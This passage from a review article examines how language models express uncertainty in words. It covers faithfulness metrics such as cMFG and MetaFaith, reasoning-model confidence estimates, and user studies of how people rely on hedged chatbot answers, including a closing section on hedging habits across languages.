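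Ulmer and colleagues' list counts "likely" and "I believe" as boosters. A model that wrote "I believe it's Lisbon" when it was wrong would therefore count as overconfident, although most readers would take the phrase as a mild warning. The formula in their paper also multiplies the wrong pairs of counts. For a model that used boosters only on right answers and hedges only on wrong ones, the formula would give zero divided by zero instead of 1. This is probably a misprint, since their description of the scale fits the standard formula.

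The experiment is therefore better evidence that social settings change how models express confidence than of exactly how well the hedges work in each setting. A company that gives its chatbot a persona, such as a cheerful shop assistant, would still need to test the chatbot's hedges with that persona switched on, because results from a neutral prompt may not apply.

### Answers with more than one claim

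Nearly all of these tests use questions with a single short answer, but a chatbot's reply may run to several paragraphs. Giving the whole reply one verdict makes long answers look worse than they are, as with the sentence about the chapel and its Flemish mason. If a reply makes five independent claims, each 90% likely to be right, all five will be right only 59% of the time. If readers take each claim as 90% certain, a single verdict would show 31 points of overconfidence where there is none.

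Scoring all the hedges in a reply together causes a different problem. Duan and colleagues average the values of the hedges in an answer because listeners tend to average several hedges in one statement. That is reasonable if the hedges all concern one claim. But in "the chapel is certainly in Kent and possibly dates from 1519", the average would be too low for the location and too high for the date.

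Scoring each claim separately avoids both problems, but the results then depend on how many easy claims the reply contains. Suppose the invented model added one obvious, true statement without a hedge to each of its 100 answers. It would make 180 plain claims, of which 24 were wrong. Its error rate among plain claims would fall from 30% to 13%, and its ECE from 0.22 to under 0.1. But a reader would get the same 24 errors without any warning, in longer answers.

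## Comparing hedges with the model's own confidence

A model's wording is faithful when it matches the model's intrinsic confidence. Testing this requires only repeated answers to the same question, whereas measures such as ECE and AUROC also need an answer key. The two kinds of test can give opposite results. For example, a model that gives the same false birthday on every run without hedging is faithful, even though it is wrong. If the model gives a different birthday each time, stating one without a hedge is unfaithful, even when that date happens to be correct.

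### Scoring the match

Yona, Aharoni and Geva introduced the usual measure in 2024. It compares the decisiveness of each claim with the model's confidence in it. To estimate confidence, they collect 20 more answers to the same question and take the share that don't contradict the claim. The faithfulness of a response is one minus the average gap between the two:

faithfulness = 1 − average over all claims of |decisiveness − confidence|

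Suppose a model is asked ten times where an explorer was born, and it answers "Lisbon" six times and "Porto" four times. Its confidence in Lisbon is 0.6. A plain "Lisbon" has a decisiveness of 1, which is 0.4 away from that confidence, so it scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. "Probably Lisbon" scores 0.9 if readers take it to mean 0.7. "Lisbon, but that's a wild guess" scores 0.6 again if they take it to mean 0.2, because hedging too much lowers the score as much as hedging too little.

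Averages of this score are hard to compare between models. If a model never hedges, its average faithfulness equals its average confidence, so a very consistent model would score 0.95 without hedging. The researchers therefore sort the answers into ten bands of confidence, average the faithfulness in each band, and give every band equal weight. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). On this measure, a model that never hedges scores about 0.5.

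A score of 0.5 is meant to be the baseline for any wording that ignores the model's confidence, but some uninformative wording scores higher. If a model hedges every answer so that readers take it to mean 0.5, the gap between that and the model's own confidence is never more than 0.5 and averages 0.25, which gives a score of 0.75.

| Wording of every answer | What readers take it to mean | cMFG |
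|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| "I think" | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| "Probably" | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| "It's about even" | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A model can therefore score well on cMFG by adding the same hedge to everything, which would be useless to a reader. A higher score is good evidence of better hedging only if decisiveness and confidence also rise and fall together.

### Results from 2024 and 2025

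The first test covered five models of the time, from Gemini Nano to GPT-4 Turbo, on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When they were told to hedge if uncertain, the highest score was 0.70, by Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure people and works. Saying "probably" in every answer would have scored slightly higher, and the correlation between decisiveness and confidence was still weak.

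Prompting a model to hedge could also change its answer. When asked who wrote the film *The Dress*, one model named Harold Pinter without hedging. With the hedging prompt, it said the writer was "probably" Alex van Warmerdam.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, including maths and science questions. Without a request to hedge, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best of five prompts for each dataset, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.62. Picking the best prompt after seeing the scores inflates the second set of averages a little, but all of them are below 0.66, the score for writing "I think" every time.

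*MetaFaith* also checked the judge model's decisiveness scores. On 300 answers with added hedges, scores from the 2024 method had a correlation of only 0.21 with people's ratings of the same hedges, compared with 0.67 for *MetaFaith*'s own method. The low correlation casts doubt on the 2024 results for hedging prompts. It hardly affects the result for the ordinary prompt, because the models hadn't hedged at all and the judge had little chance of scoring them wrongly.

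Some of the *MetaFaith* scores are hard to believe. When not asked to hedge, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini both scored 0.00 on a yes/no task. A true zero would mean that the wording of every answer was as far as possible from the model's confidence in it. More likely, most of the ten bands contained few answers or none.

Liu and colleagues conclude that methods for matching confidence to accuracy can harm faithfulness. Their most striking example is SAR, which lowered cMFG from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.10 and 0.17. SAR estimates uncertainty and does not rewrite answers, so the drop presumably means that its estimates fit the wording badly, not that the wording got worse. A method that does change the answers, by having the model state facts and reflect on them first, also lowered cMFG, to between 0.17 and 0.29. A third method, temperature scaling, raised it in half of the 16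 comparisons.

In early trials, the team tried other estimates of confidence and dropped them because they matched decisiveness poorly. That choice probably makes the models look more faithful than they would have with a different estimate.

### Whether a model has its own scale

All these scores rely on how people interpret the hedges. Liu and Cohan instead test whether a model uses each marker consistently by its own standard. They average the model's confidence over all the sentences that contain a given marker. If a model writes "likely" in three sentences with confidence of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the average for "likely" is 0.6. They also treat the absence of a hedge as a marker.

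They ran 13 models on 11 datasets, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and left out any marker that a model used fewer than ten times. They used each marker's value to predict the model's confidence on new questions. Average error ranged across models from 0.08 to 0.16 for questions from the same dataset and from 0.12 to 0.29 for questions from another. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

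The values for Qwen3-32B, an open model, show how far a marker can move:

| Marker | PopQA (obscure facts) | SimpleQA (hard facts) | HaluEval (spotting errors) | SciQ (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| "Likely" | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| "Might" | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| "Possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The model was more confident when it wrote "possibly" about school science than when it wrote "probably" about obscure facts. Easier questions would raise a marker's value a little, but if the model used "probably" with a fixed meaning, they would not raise its value from 0.58 to 0.96.

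The prompt may explain part of it. Liu and Cohan describe it as asking for markers when the model is uncertain, but it instructs the model to convey its uncertainty "by precisely hedging your answer" and to provide "only your hedged answer". A model that follows this literally will hedge even when it is certain. Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in fizzy drinks is "likely" carbon dioxide, even though none of the repeated answers disagreed. The results are therefore better evidence about how models hedge when told to than about the hedges a chatbot adds unprompted.

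The order of the markers seemed much more stable than their values. Liu and Cohan ranked each model's markers by confidence on every dataset and compared the rankings, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 no relation. Most models scored 0.68 or more. When the researchers left out the unhedged sentences, agreement fell for 11 of the 13 models:

| Model | All markers | Hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
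| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.80 |

A high score can mean little more than that the model is more confident when it doesn't hedge, because including plain statements can raise the score. Suppose a model uses four hedges, whose order is random on every dataset, and is always most confident in its plain statements. Including those statements raises the average rank correlation from zero to 0.5, or to 0.75 if the model uses only two hedges.

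That contrast is still useful to a reader, but it doesn't always hold. On the school science questions, GPT-5's plain sentences had an average confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.81 for sentences with "most likely".

Liu and Cohan also report that each model's markers had similar values. Within a dataset, the typical spread of these values was between 8% and 29% of their average. The values were closest together in the two Gemini 3 models, possibly because those models gave the same answer nearly every time. The researchers reject this kind of explanation because confidence on each task ranged from about 0 to 1. But a model could cover that range and still give the same answer every time to 95% of the questions.

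### Reasoning models and three estimates of confidence

Resampling is harder with reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Two runs may take different routes to the same result, so there may be no matching steps to compare. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored the decisiveness of individual steps and compared it with three estimates of the model's confidence.

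The first, RCC, combines token probabilities with the model's internal activity and carries uncertainty from earlier steps into later ones. The second, DeepConf, uses only the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Its score is high when one token has most of the probability and the others have very little. The third uses resampling. The researchers keep the reasoning up to a given step, have the model continue from there ten times, and count how many continuations agree with the original step.

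The three estimates gave different pictures of the same working. Here are the averages for two models, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on olympiad maths and QwQ-32B on a very hard set of expert questions:

| | Decisiveness | RCC | DeepConf | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, olympiad maths | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| QwQ-32B, expert questions | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

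On average, DeepSeek-R1-8B's wording was too confident according to RCC and resampling but too cautious according to DeepConf. QwQ-32B's wording was 6 to about 27 points too cautious on all three estimates. The ranking of the two models also depends on the estimate. Across all five datasets, DeepSeek-R1-8B was more faithful according to RCC and DeepConf, while QwQ-32B was more faithful according to resampling.

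Part of the disagreement comes from how Gani and colleagues scale DeepConf's score. The raw score has no upper limit, so they divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1. If they divided by 10 instead, DeepSeek-R1-8B's 0.91 would fall to roughly 0.73, and the model's wording would then be too confident on all three estimates.

Correlations avoid the problem of units, but they also differed between measures. From step to step, the correlation with decisiveness was 0.45 for DeepConf, 0.21 for RCC and 0.16 for resampling. DeepConf's correlation may be highest partly because DeepConf is affected by the wording itself. A sentence that opens with "Hmm, maybe" can continue in many ways, which lowers the probability of each next token however confident the model is in the claim.

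The overall scores, mostly between 0.64 and 0.79, aren't comparable with the lower scores in *MetaFaith*, because Gani and colleagues average only over the range of confidence a model shows. A model that never hedges would score 0.75 on their version if its confidence ranged from 0.6 to 0.9.

They also compared two ordinary models with versions trained on long worked solutions in maths and science. On graduate-level questions, the Llama model's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, and its working contained more hesitation and self-correction. The added doubt didn't reflect lower confidence, which rose slightly on both RCC and DeepConf. The Qwen model's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, but its DeepConf score also fell, from 0.91 to 0.82, so a little of the new caution may have been warranted.

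It isn't obvious that working should be faithful in this sense. "Maybe try x = 3" is a suggestion to test, and someone good at maths will write such things without doubting the final answer. These results are a reason for caution about reading the working as a guide to confidence. They don't contradict Tao and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 hedged better when it reasoned longer, because that finding concerned the wording of the final answer.

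### A direction for sounding unsure

Examining a model's internal computations can help explain why its wording doesn't match its confidence. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared questions that a model had answered with a lot of expressed doubt and questions it had answered with very little. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, at the last token of each question. They then subtracted the average for the low-doubt questions from the average for the high-doubt questions, which gave them a direction in activation space.

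Adding this direction to the activations while the model was answering made it express more doubt, and subtracting it made it express less. All three small models tested had such a direction. A direction derived from trivia questions also worked on two other question sets, so it isn't tied to particular facts.

This direction controls tone, which was only loosely related to how much the answers varied. Ji and colleagues measured this variation with semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. If six of ten answers are Lisbon and four are Porto, the entropy is 0.67. If the other four each name a different city, it rises to 1.23, although the model's confidence in Lisbon is 0.6 in both cases.

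The correlation between expressed doubt and semantic entropy averaged about 0.3 for the three small models and 0.60 for a larger one, Llama 3.1 70B. Those averages probably understate the link. A model that replies "I don't know" every time expresses great doubt, but its answers don't vary, so its low semantic entropy makes it look certain. Ji and colleagues call this an artefact of the measure. The small Llama model's correlation was only 0.05 on PopQA, where it refused to answer 43% of the questions.

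The researchers then used the direction to correct the wording. Where a model's answers varied more than its tone suggested, they added just enough of the direction to close the gap. The share of wrong answers that sounded confident fell by about 30% on average. Any disruption to the model would have produced some of that drop. On one question set, the small Llama model's rate of confident errors fell from 40% to 26% with the right direction and to 35% with a random one. Some of the improvement also came from models refusing to answer more often. Mistral 7B's refusals on PopQA, for example, rose from 15% to 44%.

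### Whether consistency is confidence

A model can give the same answer every time because its training text repeated a popular myth. It is debatable whether that amounts to confidence, since a person can also repeat a rehearsed answer without believing it. The measurement also depends on settings, such as temperature, that don't change what the model has learned. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the next token is Lisbon with a probability of 0.6 or Porto with a probability of 0.4. Lisbon's probability rises to 0.69 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.98 at 0.1. An unhedged "Lisbon" would therefore be rated unfaithful at a temperature of 1 but almost perfectly faithful at 0.1.

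The share of matching answers also depends on how researchers collect them. Liu and Cohan sampled at a temperature of 1, while *MetaFaith* used beam search to keep the 20 most probable responses instead of drawing at random. With beam search, an answer with a probability of 90% and one with a probability of 1% may each fill one of the 20 places, so the share of matching answers may not match the model's probabilities.

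A model's measured confidence depends on the rule for deciding when two answers differ. If a model says "Hawaii" half the time and "Honolulu, Hawaii" the other half, Yona, Aharoni and Geva would count it as fully confident because none of its answers contradict each other. Under a rule that requires answers to have the same meaning, its confidence would be 0.5. The researchers chose the looser rule because models often add details.

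The comparison also depends on which version of the model is measured. Yona, Geva and Matias point to growing evidence that models are well calibrated after pretraining but lose some of that calibration in later training. They suggest that the pretrained version is often the best guide to a model's knowledge. If that version answers "Lisbon" 60% of the time and the finished chatbot does so 95% of the time, an unhedged "Lisbon" matches the chatbot's confidence but hides the pretrained model's greater uncertainty.

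They answer the worry about belief by defining the hedge in terms of the model's behaviour. "I am uncertain" then means that the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. This makes the claim testable, but few readers would take the words that way, because someone who reads "probably Lisbon" wants to know about the explorer rather than what the chatbot would write next time.

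Low consistency does, however, limit how accurate a model can be. Lisbon and Porto can't both be the birthplace, so a model that is split 60 to 40 between them can't be right in more than 60% of its runs. If it states either answer without a hedge, it is overconfident, whatever we think about machine belief. High consistency doesn't show that a model is accurate, because it may make the same error in every run. The finding that models make plain statements when their answers conflict is therefore better supported than any claim about how sure they are when their answers agree.

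### Truth or confidence as the standard

Researchers disagree about whether a model's hedges should match its confidence or its actual reliability. Yona, Aharoni and Geva argue for confidence, for two reasons. First, a model may be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Requiring calibration would then make it hedge all of them equally, and the hedges would be useless. Second, hedging can be dishonest. A model trained on conspiracy theories might be very confident in a false claim, and making it write "I think, but I'm really not sure" would misrepresent that confidence.

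The first argument holds only if a model's confidence contains no information about correctness, and it usually contains some. Suppose answers given with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, and answers given with 50% confidence are right 40% of the time. A developer could choose hedges that convey 70% and 40%, and readers could still tell the more reliable answers from the less reliable ones.

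The second argument is stronger, but it assumes that a hedge describes the model. "I'm sure" can be read that way, but "it's very likely" is a claim about the world, and it is false for the conspiracy theory. A reader would be better off with the hedge. The honesty argument applies best to phrases that describe the speaker, and a chatbot could avoid those when they would mislead.

Yona, Geva and Matias simulate a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5% by refusing the questions it is least sure of, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, it would withhold about 28%. Hedging lets the reader see those answers, with a warning. This is a good practical argument for hedging over refusing, but it applies equally well if the hedges follow accuracy rather than the model's confidence.

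They also argue that faithfulness is easier to achieve, because the model's confidence is already inside the system and the truth is not. But the model may not be able to use that confidence in a single answer, since researchers need 20 extra runs to measure it. Ji and colleagues offer some support, as they could partly predict semantic entropy from the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. However, their predictor, like the one in the earlier BlenderBot experiment, may only be learning which questions are hard.

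Judging hedges by the model's confidence gives the same result as judging them by its accuracy when that confidence is calibrated. If answers with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time, wording that conveys 60% meets both standards. If those answers are right only 40% of the time, the standards conflict, and a reader deciding whether to act on "probably Lisbon" needs wording that conveys 40%.

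Some evidence suggests that improving calibration need not harm faithfulness, or the reverse. For seven of the 13 models that Liu and Cohan tested, the confidence behind a marker correlated above 0.6 with the model's accuracy across datasets. Yeh and colleagues report that their method, which rewrites a model's answers to express a corrected level of confidence, substantially improved both calibration and faithfulness across models and question sets.

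Another advantage of faithfulness is that users can check it before anyone knows the right answer, as with a forecast or an open research question. A user can ask the chatbot the same question ten times in separate chats. If it answers without hedging but the answers conflict, the unhedged wording was unjustified.

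## Testing whether readers rely on hedged answers appropriately

Most chatbot users read one answer and decide whether to rely on it, so even an accurate hedge helps only if it improves that decision. Reliance is appropriate when readers act on correct answers and not on wrong ones. A hedge can fail by leaving readers too trusting of wrong answers or by discouraging them from relying on correct ones.

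### What readers believe and what they do

Surveys of probability words only measure what readers think a phrase means. Two people may both take "probably" to mean 75%, yet one accepts the answer because little depends on it while the other looks it up. To find out what readers do, researchers have to give them a hedged answer and let them choose whether to accept it or check it.

Some experiments resemble the surveys and ask readers to estimate the chance that an answer is right. These estimates are easy to compare with accuracy but may predict behaviour poorly. Windschitl and Wells found that people's intentions to act were better predicted by how they described their uncertainty in words than by the numbers they gave. They suggest that numbers prompt deliberate, rule-based reasoning, whereas many everyday decisions are more intuitive.

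Other experiments let readers accept an answer or look it up. In one version of Zhou and colleagues' capital-cities game, readers gained a point for accepting a right answer, lost a point for accepting a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking it up. If a reader thinks the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score from accepting it is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so accepting is better than looking it up when p is above 50%. If accepting a wrong answer lost three points instead of one, accepting would be better only above 75%. Reliance rates therefore depend on the stakes as well as the wording. The points in this game did not affect anyone's pay.

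In a third design, researchers show readers the AI's answer, ask for their own, and count how often the two agree. People may agree because they already knew the answer, so Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, included a group that never saw the AI's answers. That group gave the same answer as the AI 58% of the time, compared with 81% for people who saw its unhedged answers, so seeing the answers accounts for only about 23 percentage points of the agreement.

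### Whether a missing hedge signals certainty

The capital-cities game is the main evidence that readers treat plain statements as confident. In its first version, people relied on plain statements 86% of the time and on boosters 89% of the time, but on clear expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", only 9.5% of the time. With only 25 participants, the difference between 86% and 89% is too small to show whether plain statements or boosters sound more confident.

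Milder hedges divided the participants:

| Opening | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "It's very likely it's" | 56% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |

Each person accounts for four percentage points, so only three more people relied on "likely" than on "very likely". The gap between "probable" and "likely" is harder to dismiss, because 17 people relied on one and six on the other, although Sherman Kent's table lists them as synonyms.

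The participants saw plain openings mixed with doubtful ones, and this contrast may have made the plain ones sound more confident than they would alone. Readers of a chatbot that never hedges don't see this contrast. If the chatbot began hedging some answers, readers might trust its unhedged answers more, including the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence on this.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

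Kim and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes/no medical questions. Most of them saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine, which Microsoft's Copilot had actually given in July 2023. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw no hedges. For two other groups, half the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like…"). Everyone could search the internet.

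First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised the accuracy of people's own answers from 64% to 73%. With impersonal hedges, agreement was 78% and accuracy 68%, neither significantly different from the results without hedges. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, so the study doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones, although Kim and colleagues conclude that the choice of words matters.

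The randomly placed hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong, but they still improved accuracy, probably because they prompted people to do their own searches. In the first-person group, people reported searching for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. Searching was a good idea in this experiment because the AI was right only half the time. People with no AI answers nearly always searched, and they got 74% right, slightly more than any group that saw the AI.

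A breakdown by whether the AI was right gives a fuller picture:

| What participants saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
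| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

If the absence of a hedge had made people trust an answer too much, their accuracy on the AI's unhedged errors should have fallen below 33%, the level when the AI never hedged. It stayed the same in the impersonal group and was about 11 points higher in the first-person group, where the hedges seem to have made people warier of all the AI's answers. People did accept unhedged right answers slightly more often than when the AI never hedged, so hedging some answers may add a little trust in the rest, but there is no sign that it did harm here. The larger problem was that people accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers when nothing was hedged.

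### When a hedge costs correct answers

Hedges also made people reject some right answers. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised accuracy by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong but lowered it by 11.7 points when the AI was right. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on w, the share of hedged answers that are wrong:

change in readers' accuracy = w × gain − (1 − w) × loss

The hedge does more good than harm when w is above loss ÷ (loss + gain). For impersonal hedges, that is 11.7 ÷ 26.9, or 43%. First-person hedges gained 8.4 points and lost 3.0, so they break even at 26%. (Kim and colleagues also give a slightly different figure for one of the groups, which would raise this to 31%.)

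We can apply these gains and losses to the invented model:

| Answers that carry the hedge | Share wrong | Change with first-person hedges | Change with impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 it already hedges | 60% | +3.8 points | +4.4 points |
| All 100 | 36% | +1.1 points | −2.0 points |
| Only the 80 it now states plainly | 30% | +0.4 points | −3.6 points |

Impersonal hedges help readers when the model puts them on its weaker answers and hurt readers when it puts them on every answer. The thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions. Yes/no questions also make hedges look more helpful than they are, because a reader who rejects a wrong "yes" automatically has the right answer, while a reader who rejects a wrong capital city still has to find the right one.

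The calculation gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. If accepting a wrong answer did ten times as much harm, impersonal hedges would be worthwhile once 7% of the hedged answers were wrong. A medical chatbot could therefore reasonably hedge far more often than a quiz chatbot of the same accuracy.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much it matters where hedges appear. They showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game in which a person tells an AI which pieces to place but cannot see the board. Participants who were given the AI's original messages accepted 78% of its wrong placements and could not tell right placements from wrong ones. For another group, the researchers added a precise description of each piece, and a hedge whenever the placement was wrong. That group accepted only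 36% of the wrong placements but still accepted 74% of the right ones.

This is close to the best that hedges could do, because the researchers knew which placements were wrong and never hedged a right one. The descriptions also account for part of the improvement. For a further group, Poelitz and colleagues added hedges based on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, which barely separated right from wrong (an AUROC of about 0.55). People noticed those hedges but made no better decisions.

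### Longer explanations and readers with nowhere to check

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, used the estimation design. Across several experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. When readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6, only slightly better than guessing. The models' token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions.

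The researchers then varied the wording, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34, while the barest responses had about nine words and contained only the hedge and the answer. Readers rightly lowered their estimates when the wording was doubtful. But they also raised them when the explanation was longer, although long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long explanation after "I'm not sure" may therefore undo some of the hedge's effect.

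To see what well-matched hedges would do, Steyvers and colleagues kept only readers' estimates for answers whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. No reader used a system that hedged this way. In this subset, readers' estimates improved, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not.

The results probably differ from the medical study's because readers could respond to a warning in different ways. People answering the medical questions could search the internet, whereas participants in this experiment were told to rely on the model's response and their own knowledge. That knowledge was of little use. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers to the same questions.

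### The same hedge from different chatbots

How much readers rely on a hedge also depends on what other phrases the same agent uses. *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used the accept-or-look-up game in three experiments with 50 people each. In one, everyone played with two AI agents. Both used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's", but one mixed them with boosters and the other with openly doubtful phrases. People relied on the moderate phrases about 5 points more often when they came from the agent that also used doubtful phrases.

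Reading them that way makes sense, since "pretty sure" is the most confident thing the doubtful agent ever says. But it means that no fixed table of probabilities can fully predict how readers will respond to a particular chatbot.

People also relied on doubtful answers to university-level mathematics questions 15% of the time, compared with 6 to 7% for philosophy, religion and law. *Rel-A.I.* suggests that people expect machines to be good at calculation. Adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by less than 3 percentage points. The paper's summary gives a figure of 30%, but that compares people who found the agent more competent with people who found it less competent, so it doesn't show that a greeting can cause such a change.

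The significance tests in these experiments look stronger than they are. The researchers appear to have drawn 1,000 random resamples of the data for each of the confident and doubtful agents and treated the resample averages as separate observations. With enough resamples, almost any difference would pass such a test. The 5-point effect is plausible, but the experiment needs repeating with more people.

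*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people agreed more often with a warm chatbot specifically when its answer was wrong and other sources contradicted it.

Xu, Song and Lee studied which level of doubt readers prefer by giving 156 people simulated AI help in Codenames, a game in which players guess words from a clue. Participants trusted the AI more, were more satisfied and performed better when it expressed medium uncertainty than when it expressed high or low uncertainty, however accurate it was. If people prefer moderate hedging regardless of accuracy, a developer who aims only to satisfy users could end up with a chatbot that adds the same uninformative hedge to every answer.

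### Trust after a mistake

Psychologists have found that confident people are more persuasive but can lose more trust when they are wrong. Tenney and colleagues (2007) had people read testimony from witnesses in a mock trial. Readers found confident witnesses more believable until one of their statements turned out to be wrong. A witness who had been sure of the mistaken detail then lost more credibility than one who had admitted doubt about it. Vullioud and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern with advice. People tended to follow the more confident of two advisers, but when both proved wrong, they trusted the confident one less. The researchers explain this by treating confidence as a commitment for which listeners hold the speaker responsible.

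Zhou and colleagues found something similar with an AI system. Three new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds of the capital-cities game and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. When the system's hedges and boosters always matched its accuracy, people made the right choice 97% of the time. For a second group, the system attached boosters to five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Even in the later rounds, when the wording was accurate again, this group chose correctly only 86% of the time. For the third group, the system instead hedged five right answers early on, and people's accuracy recovered to 98%. The researchers removed the worst-scoring fifth of participants, so ordinary users would probably do less well.

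These benefits of hedging depend on readers finding out about mistakes, and chatbot users often don't. Without that feedback, people mostly see hedging as a weakness. In *Rel-A.I.*, where people never saw the answers, 74% were willing to work with the confident agent again and 40% with the doubtful one. In Kim and colleagues' study, first-person hedges had a similar but smaller effect, lowering people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Companies that want people to keep using their chatbots have a reason to avoid hedges, at least until users discover the errors.

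### Words or numbers

A chatbot could avoid much of the ambiguity of hedges by writing "70%" instead of "probably", since every reader would at least start from the same figure. Numbers are also easier to check against accuracy, and readers can use them to weigh risks, for example by comparing the harm an error would do with the trouble of looking up the answer.

Kim and colleagues give the usual case for words, which is that people, including experts, often misinterpret numerical probabilities, and many find words more natural. Another objection to numbers is that they imply precision the model lacks. The invented model's hedged answers were right in 8 of 20 cases, or 40%. With a sample that small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 22% to 61%, so stating it as 40% would imply too much precision.

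If more testing showed that 800 of 2,000 hedged answers were right, the range would shrink to 38–42%, but the figure would still apply only to the kind of question tested.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because "probably" is based on no more information than "70%". Using the word only obscures how little the developer knows and leaves the reader unsure what it means. A chatbot can make a number less precise by rounding it or giving a range ("somewhere between 20% and 60%"). Admitting uncertainty need not make readers trust the chatbot much less, either. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues note growing evidence that openly stating the uncertainty around a statistic does not undermine its credibility.

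The better objection is that the number may be a poor guide to the model's reliability. In Tao and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4's hedges were far more informative than its numerical scores, while the reverse was true of GPT-5. A developer would have to test both on the model they are using before choosing one.

Showing readers a numerical uncertainty score doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Showing one group a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, as a percentage on a bar, lowered people's confidence in their own answers but did not reliably make those answers more accurate. Splitting the score up did not solve the problem. People who saw a score for each step of the argument did less checking of their own, and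 people who saw the uncertain words highlighted agreed with the AI more often.

Villavicencio and colleagues used the model's own scores, which are often overconfident, so the result may reflect the scores' poor calibration rather than a problem with numbers in general. They also had no group that saw verbal hedges. A fairer test would use well-calibrated confidence levels, show one group "probably", another "70%" and a third "probably (about 70%)", and let everyone look up the answer.

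## Testing in languages with other hedging habits or grammatical source marking

Nearly all the experiments described so far used English, and Liu and Cohan name other languages and cultures as a gap in their work. Languages differ in how often people hedge and in how seriously listeners take a hedge. Some also have grammar that requires a speaker reporting an event to indicate whether they saw it or heard about it.

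### Hedging habits in five languages

Linguists have found that Japanese speakers often make ordinary claims with weak expressions such as "I think" and "maybe", while German and Mandarin speakers use more boosters. English and French speakers tend to use expressions of intermediate strength, such as "I believe". *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested whether models follow these habits by giving GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models the same 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in all five languages.

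Each prompt contained ten worked examples, half with a phrase expressing doubt and half with a phrase expressing certainty. Speakers of the language had supplied these phrases. Three annotators per language then rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and the researchers sorted the phrases into weak, moderate and strong.

GPT-4o broadly followed the habits of human speakers, even though the examples were evenly balanced in every language. Weak expressions made up 59% of its markers in Japanese but 4% in English. Strong expressions made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin.

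Rathi and colleagues calculated these shares after dropping the many replies in which GPT-4o didn't follow the format and gave no marker. That removed more than 70% of its replies in English and Mandarin. The shares therefore describe which markers GPT-4o used when it gave one, but not how often it would hedge in an ordinary chat.

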